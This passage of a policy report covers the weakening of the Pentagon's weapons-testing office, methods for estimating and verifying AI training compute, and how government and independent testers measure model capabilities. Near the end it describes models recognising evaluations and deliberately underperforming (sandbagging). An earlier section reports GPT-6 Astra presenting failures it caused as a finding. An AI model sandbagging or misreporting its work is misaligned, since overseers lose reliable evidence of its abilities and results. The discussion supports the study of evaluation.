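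Amy Henninger, who became director in March 2026, hopes to use technology to replace some of the lost capacity. At her confirmation hearing, she said she wanted "automation everywhere", though not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). Software could help a small staff analyse test data, but it would not restore their access to classified rooms or their standing with the services.

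### The missing reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. A Pentagon official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a restricted network because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The official did not say whether future reports would be public.

Removing the links does little to address the worry about AI, though the worry is plausible. POGO found that many of the files were still at their old addresses in mid-August, and it has archived copies. Foreign intelligence services have had decades to download the older files. The change mainly affects readers who don't know where to look.

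It also appears to be illegal. One law requires the director to give Congress a version of the annual report with no restrictions on sharing, and another requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send Congress on a public website. Congress tightened the first law in 2022, around the time the Biden administration tried to restrict the reports and gave up after public criticism.

### Which protections failed first

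The office first lost the protections that rested on custom. No law required its contract with IDA, which ended within days. Its deputy directors were senior executives who ranked roughly with two-star generals, which helped them in disputes with the services and kept the office steady when directors changed. Hegseth immediately put them on leave, and action officers without supervisory authority later took over their jobs.

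Vague laws gave little more protection. The law entitled the director to "sufficient" staff but gave no number, so Hegseth could decide that 30 civilians were enough. The Pentagon must also analyse the likely effects before it cuts civilian jobs, but GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that it had not done so consistently in 2025 or in earlier years.

The law also requires the President to tell Congress why he is removing a director. But the office had only an acting head in May 2025, and Hegseth replaced him with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing. Quade ran the office for ten months, and the tests he oversaw included the Navy's.

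Specific duties have lasted better than vague ones and are easier to defend, but someone still has to enforce them. The law still requires the director to approve test plans and to report before full production. The office also sent Congress its annual report for 2025, though DOT&E dates the submission to March 16, about six weeks after the legal deadline. The equally specific rule on publishing reports lasted only until July 2026.

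Congress has tried to repair some of the damage. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces amendments from December 2025 that require the Secretary to request enough money for the office and to fund its contracts with research centres such as IDA. The amendments set no minimum amount, and the administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. Congress also told the director to make testing support the objectives of the weapons-buying system, which a Secretary who wants to buy weapons faster could use to justify less testing.

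Opponents in Congress tried to abolish the testing office in the defence bill for fiscal year 1996 but failed. Hegseth achieved much of what they wanted with a two-page memo, because the office reports to the Secretary whose weapons it tests. CAPE is in the same position. GAO is outside the Pentagon, so Hegseth could not cut its staff when it investigated, but he could still limit what the public saw. In July 2026, the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 by labelling it controlled information.

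An AI testing office would face a similar risk inside a department that promotes the AI industry or buys its models. Its founders could write a minimum budget into law and give the office its own copy of the test data, so that it would not lose access if one contract ended.

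## Checking claims about training compute

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. The two calculations use different records, so a large error in one will usually make the two estimates disagree.

### What depends on the figure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California total includes compute from the original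 training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is extra training on more specialised material. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain why lawmakers chose compute. It tends to rise with a model's abilities, developers can estimate it before training starts, and few small companies or universities can afford enough of it to reach the thresholds. Because compute does not measure danger directly, Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold only as an initial filter that triggers closer examination. A developer near a threshold may prefer whichever method of estimating compute gives the lower number, to avoid that examination.

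Published training costs also affect stock prices. In January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, after investors noticed how cheaply the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently trained its models. The same low figure became part of a debate in Washington about whether American limits on chip exports to China were working.

### Two ways to count operations

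The first method needs only two facts about the model:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, that the model uses for each token. D is the number of training tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

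N can be much smaller than the model's advertised size. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1, a more detailed calculation raises the total by about 7%, from 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

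C = K × H × U × T

K is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and T is the length of the training run in seconds. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other chips to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives a typical range of 20% to 60%.

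Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an analyst who looks up the wrong speed can double or halve the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Developers can use either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

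The two methods agree fairly well. Among 23 models with enough published information to try both, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work that found differences of at most a factor of two, even when the analysts had to guess some inputs.

### A training run near the California line

Suppose a developer reports that its new model uses 8 × 10¹¹ parameters per token and was trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 8 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the California threshold.

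An assessment office then counts 40,000 chips in the developer's data centre, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip with 16-bit numbers. The developer used the chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and the office assumes 40% utilisation. The second formula gives 40,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the line.

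At full speed, the chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so the model exceeds California's threshold if utilisation was above about 33%. The developer's figure implies utilisation of 23%, which is poor but within the normal range. The discrepancy does not show that the developer lied, because the office's total depends on an assumption it has yet to check, and honest estimates can differ by this much.

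The office and the developer can reconcile their figures by checking several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | What it would mean here | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran slowly | Average utilisation was 23%, not 40% | Logs of tokens processed per second |
| The run was shorter | Training took 53 days at 40%, and the chips did other work or sat idle for 37 | The job scheduler's start and stop times |
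| The developer left out some training | The model processed about 11 trillion more tokens | Logs and saved copies of the model from every stage |
| The chips repeated some calculations | The developer's total rises to as much as 9.6 × 10²⁵ | The training code and its settings |

The last explanation is possible because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. In the extreme case, this adds two operations per parameter, so the 6 in the first formula becomes an 8. The European Commission lets developers leave out these repeated operations.

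The speed logs are probably the best place to start. If the developer is right about the 90 days and the number of tokens, the logs should show an average of about 1.9 million tokens per second. At 40% utilisation they would show 3.3 million. Developers watch training speed closely because slow chips waste money, so it would be suspicious if a developer claimed that nobody recorded it.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two methods as evidence of non-compliance. That test might detect a crude fraud, but it would miss this case, where a factor of 1.7 determines whether the law applies. The disagreement would not matter in Europe, since both figures are far above the threshold of 10²⁵.

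### DeepSeek's $6 million

The dispute over DeepSeek's training cost was mainly about which work to count. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, published in December 2024, gave a cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

The compute behind this figure is plausible. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reported chip-hours could have supplied 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, which implies 33% utilisation. Measured against the peak 8-bit speed, utilisation is about half that, and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work. But DeepSeek supplied all of these inputs, so the calculation shows only that its account is internally consistent.

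*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls the $6 million figure "misleadingly low". Its main example of a missing cost is the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to improve V3 through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). DeepSeek had not published the cost of training R1.

This omission was probably small. DeepSeek built R1 from an early version of V3, so adding the full cost of both models would count some training twice. In September 2025, the company put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000, or about 5% of the V3 figure.

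The cost of research is probably a much bigger omission. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. If DeepSeek divided its compute in a similar way, the whole project used more than twice as much as the final run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that companies need such experiments before they commit to a long and expensive run.

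DeepSeek's report stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. Much of the press coverage left out that condition, as it did with CBO's estimate for Golden Dome. The better figure depends on the reader's question. A company that wants to repeat the training with DeepSeek's published recipe needs the cost of the final run, but an investor who wants to know how many chips AI companies will buy needs the cost of the whole project.

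### What the total should include

A law that sets a compute threshold also has to specify which compute to count. The European Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, with several exceptions. Casper and colleagues want to count almost all the compute a developer uses on the project, to leave fewer loopholes. Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower total that is easier to measure, based on the computation that directly changes the released model's parameters.

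| Does it count? | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or abandoned runs | No, if only the lessons survive | Yes | No |
| Making private synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | Yes | No |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Yes | No, if it adds no abilities | Yes |
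| Serving customers after release | No | No | No |

Synthetic data, which is training material that another model wrote, can change the result by itself. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Suppose that a model of the same size wrote a fifth of the tokens in the invented case, and that the developer kept one in ten of the tokens generated. It would have generated 30 trillion tokens to get the three trillion it used. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

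That is almost exactly the office's estimate. The developer could then be right about its final run, and the office about everything the chips did. But they would still not know whether the model was above California's threshold, because SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A lawyer or a court would have to decide that, and better chip records would not help.

Reinforcement learning is less controversial but harder to count with the first formula. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹. An analyst who counted just the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models also generate many attempts during reinforcement learning, though the ratio is not necessarily as extreme. The hardware method counts all of this compute, as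 long as it runs on chips the analyst knows about.

Inference (running a trained model) counts toward a training total when it produces training material, but not when it answers customers. This leaves a gap in the thresholds, because a released model can often give better answers by using more compute on each question, which doesn't change its training total.

Every exemption also gives developers a reason to move work into the exempt category. Casper and colleagues would exempt free models and data that other organisations have published, but point out that a developer could publish its own half-finished model and then treat it as free. They suggest counting anything the same developer released in the six months or so before the project began. They also want separate thresholds for compute and money, since a developer could reduce its compute by paying people to write data that a model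 would otherwise generate.

The disagreement over safety training is harder to resolve. Counting it could discourage a developer near the threshold from making its model safer. But excluding it requires someone to judge whether the training also made the model more capable, which Erben and colleagues consider difficult. The Commission is probably right to count it, because safety training is usually a small part of the total and few developers would be close enough to the threshold for it to matter.

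### What outsiders can estimate

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have. It uses the two formulas when developers publish enough information. Otherwise it often estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests, since models trained with more compute usually do better.

Epoch tested this last method on models whose training compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Such estimates can show that a model is far from a threshold, but they are of little use when it is close to one. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, ranged from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model could have been on either side of California's threshold.

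Even a rough estimate can correct a bad mistake. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above today's models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts this figure in its most reliable category. Even if that estimate were four times too high, Grok-3 would still exceed the threshold and Brookings' statement would be badly wrong. Epoch has projected that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

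In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, although the model was a year old and the compute used to train leading models had been growing roughly fivefold each year. Either developers are enlarging their final training runs more slowly, or they no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell how large those runs are.

Data centres are easier to see than training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite photographs and use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove. From that they estimate the power available to the computers, and then the likely number of chips. They also use company statements and local permits, such as those for backup generators. At one Google site in Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity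 of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit.

Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. It has also made larger mistakes, as when its model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the analysts had misidentified the type of cooling.

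This method works without the owner's help, even in other countries. In a November 2026 study listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's largest site. But Epoch's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its work harder to repeat. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has a similar model but sells it privately.

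Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates OpenAI's computing capacity by two methods, one based on the electrical power OpenAI had disclosed and the other on its reported spending on cloud computing. For the end of 2025, the power method gave the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips and the spending method gave 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

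The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In a leaked memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured in electrical power, was about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. OpenAI's estimate may also be biased, since the two companies compete.

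A company's total capacity reveals little about any one model. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, 1.74 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. OpenAI could clearly train a model above California's threshold, so an assessor would have to find out how it used the chips.

### Confirming the records

Cloud companies are the most useful independent source, because their invoices show how many chips a developer rented and for how long. They also hold data on network traffic, which can help distinguish a large training run from ordinary use. Invoices do not show how fully the developer used the chips, and a developer might split a run between several providers. Some developers belong to companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, so any invoices come from inside the same business. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside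 Europe, where the EU would need other governments' help to demand records.

Power use is a good check on the number of chips. Based on Epoch's figures for servers and other equipment, the 40,000 chips in the invented case would need about 58 megawatts. A power meter could expose a developer that declared only 10,000. But a chip also uses electricity while it repeats calculations or works on another project, so the meter could not show whether the run reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes meters that detect tampering and devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and it notes the same limitation.

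The developer's own logs are the most detailed evidence and the easiest to falsify. They can also be hard to use because hardware fails often, about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages instead of demanding a log for every chip. An office that accepts averages should still check some of the underlying logs. It could choose them at random and compare them with invoices and meter readings for the same days. Faking all three records consistently would require several people to cooperate, and any of them might report it.

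In principle, chips could keep records that their owner cannot alter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites expert opinions on what this would take, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". For now, an office would have to rely on people with access to the developer's records.

None of these checks will find a training run that the developer never mentioned. An office needs a list of large data centres and their users to find one. Cloud companies could supply this list if the law required them to identify their biggest customers, as banks must. Employees who can safely report violations would help too.

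### Where a second estimate is enough

An office can settle many cases knowing only the number of chips and the length of the training run. If utilisation is between 20% and 60%, a cluster of 40,000 H100s needs at least about 49 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and will almost certainly have passed that level after 146 days. An outside estimate is therefore enough for runs shorter or longer than this range. For runs within it, like the invented one, the office has to see the logs. It then has only utilisation left to verify, so a complete rival estimate adds little.

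An independent estimate for a missile such as Sentinel depends on the sponsor's description of the project. The office can avoid that dependence by using a chip count, but not if it takes the number of chips and their utilisation from the developer.

Compute estimates can also be checked against results much sooner than weapons cost estimates. A developer can forecast its total shortly before training and compare the forecast with the logs a few months later. An assessment office could build a record of which developers forecast accurately and which always came in just below a threshold.

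The bigger weakness is that a correct compute total may not reveal which models need attention. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5, although it probably used more overall, including experiments. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. To find such models, an office will have to test what models can do.

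## Checking claims about what models can do

The most direct way to check whether a model can do a task is to give it the task and grade the result. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already do this. They test models from several developers, sometimes before release, and publish some of their findings.

### The two government testers

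Both bodies started in 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes" and dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. No statute created either of them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry.

Neither CAISI nor AISI can force a developer to hand over a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements with major developers, focused on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years of its founding, also with the developers' cooperation. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. CAISI started much smaller. For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it.

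CAISI's most detailed public evaluations in 2026 have been of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. American developers mostly give access in private, and the results usually stay private too, although the US and UK AI safety institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The public can therefore learn much more about CAISI's findings on DeepSeek than on OpenAI, which is awkward for an office inside the department that promotes American industry. NIST also lists an agreement for CAISI to help evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy.

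### Testing under the June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The government can get access up to 30 days ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had rescinded, required some developers to report their safety tests. It did not encourage them to share the models themselves, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* notes.

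The new order gave federal agencies until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks and deciding which count as a "covered frontier model". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes a central role for the director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The testing may build on CAISI's work. Developers can decline, though Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests taking part may become an industry norm.

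Critics object that nobody outside the process can judge it, because the criteria are classified and the order subjects the government's access to "nondisclosure requirements" (quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order*, 2026). The public may never learn where the government set the threshold or how a particular model performed. A developer could announce that the government had tested its model, and customers would not know whether the result was reassuring.

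Some of this secrecy can be justified. Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which makes the test useless. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and a published threshold would show developers how to stay just below it. But these are mainly reasons to protect the questions and the attack methods. AISI has published success rates, costs and test conditions for very dangerous abilities, and cleared congressional staff could see the rest, as they could have with Golden Dome.

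### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek's own scores put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model's capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Both sides used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CAISI chose nine before it saw the results:

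| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
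| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined these scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Opus 4.6 scored 999 points and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 would solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about three times in four.

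The table is detailed enough for a simple reconciliation. CAISI singles out three tests that DeepSeek had not reported and on which its model did badly: the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On those three, Opus 4.6 averages 56% and DeepSeek V4 41%. On the other six, DeepSeek V4 is slightly ahead, 87.8% to 87.2%. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about which tests to include.

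The size of the lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. A simple average of all nine puts Opus 4.6 ahead by 4.8 points. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted for a fifth of the result and each maths test for a fifteenth. Weighting the percentages this way widens the lead to 7.7 points. CAISI's choice is defensible, since three similar maths competitions shouldn't count three times, but someone who cares mostly about mathematics could justify different weights.

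None of this shows that DeepSeek reported false numbers, and CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek may have picked the tests that suited its model, or trained the model on material that resembled well-known tests. The model may also simply be worse at long practical tasks than at exam questions. CAISI's results can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the tests DeepSeek selected gave too favourable a picture.

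CAISI has an obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that earlier DeepSeek models lagged American ones even on cost, but the 2026 evaluation found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Choosing the tests in advance was a better protection against bias, because it stopped CAISI from dropping tests on which DeepSeek did well.

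### Why honest testers get different scores

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much a model's score can vary on the same benchmark. In November 2025, Moonshot reported 71.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, while CAISI measured 56.2%. CAISI also measured lower scores than other developers had reported, which makes the 15-point gap less suspicious than it looks on its own. GPT-5 scored 63.0%, 12 points below the 74.9% OpenAI had reported, and Opus 4 scored 66.7%, compared with Anthropic's 72.5%.

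CAISI thinks its scores on this benchmark are usually lower than other testers' because the instructions, software and budget differ. The software around a model, often called scaffolding, lets it run programs, read files and try again after an error. A developer knows its own model well and can tune all three to suit it, while an outside tester usually gives every model the same set-up. The developer's score is therefore a better guide to what a skilled user can achieve, but the tester's is more useful for comparing models.

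The number of tokens a model can use also affects its results, because with more tokens it can reason longer and try more approaches. CAISI limited DeepSeek V4 to the equivalent of 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on PortBench. The usual limit for a simulated attack on a whole company network is 100 million. AISI plots its results on that network against the number of tokens used, which is more informative than a single score because it shows whether a model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

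The number of attempts can change the result even more. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on this simulated network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

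Moonshot could truthfully have said either that Kimi K3 could carry out the whole attack or that it failed nine times out of ten. If a model's true success rate is 10%, a tester who tries five times has a 59% chance of seeing no successes (0.9⁵), while a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one. The average success rate matters most to a customer who wants reliable software, but a criminal may need only one success.

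Contamination can make scores too high. If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the internet, they may have been in a model's training data, and the model can score well from memory. Private tests reduce this risk, but each use exposes the questions a little. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented chips, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. A closed model runs only on the developer's computers, so the questions may pass through the developer's systems, and the tester needs an agreement that nobody will keep them.

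An assessment office would have to check the benchmark as well as the score, because a developer can report an accurate score on a flawed benchmark. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight benchmarks. Epoch judged one sound and three flawed, and could not find enough information to judge the other four.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In the second comparison, a developer gave its own model an alarming rating. OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities, and a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Before OpenAI released the first Astra model, it wrote that it could not rule out this level. It later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at that model's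 launch in November 2026.

AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. "The Last Ones" had a weak path that the designers had put there for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The results came out on December 1:

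| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

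### Benchmarks and real work

The third comparison is between two kinds of test by Epoch AI. It combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.2's score as 174, then a record. On the office tasks, however, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models tested fully met the employee standard on any task.

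A month earlier, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the companies' previous models, had both scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model was much better at Epoch's work than its old one, while OpenAI's was no better despite its higher benchmark scores.

A single index can hide differences in what models do well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software by 167 to 164. Small gaps in the index also don't mean much. By late October, Epoch was giving Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, the same as Lee's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

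Benchmarks also tend to consist of tasks that a computer can grade, and office work often can't be graded that way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did this would have to redo the work, but most benchmarks would not test for this kind of mistake.

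The office test has its own weaknesses. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a model that went from 0% to 100% on one of them would gain nine points overall, about half the 17-point gap that Epoch found in November. The graders normally do this kind of work themselves and may be stricter than an ordinary client. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which is sensible for a test of what remains difficult but partly explains why no model passed any task. The gap is good evidence that models that tie on benchmarks can perform differently at work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 would be the better choice for another employer.

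### What a failure can prove

A successful test shows that a model can do something under the test's conditions. A failed test is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a better set-up, a bigger budget or ten more tries. Researchers therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on ability. A success is strong evidence of ability unless the questions leaked or the test was easier than the real task, in which case the bound can be too high.

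Suppose a model fails a test ten times in a row. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten times about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a government can easily afford. But the extra runs would only rule out a higher success rate with the set-up tested.

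Proving that a model can't do something is harder than proving that it can. A developer can show that its model can repair software by having it do so. To show that the model can't help build a weapon, the developer has to establish that nobody will find a way, including people with more time and better tools than the testers had.

A negative result also goes out of date quickly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 failed to take full control in any of the 41 tasks in a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser. By November, another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The two tests are not directly comparable, partly because GLM 5.3 could study patches that users had not yet received. Still, a regulator who had decided in July that open-weight models couldn't build working browser attacks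 would have been wrong within four months.

Models can also recognise tests. They may pick up on clues such as made-up company names or an unusually tidy problem, and they sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. A missile performs the same whether or not it is being tested, but a model may not. This matters more for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its user, than for tests of ability. Recognising an ability test can lower a model's score if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. It can also raise the score, because a model that identifies a task as a likely exercise may infer that the designers have left a solution to find.

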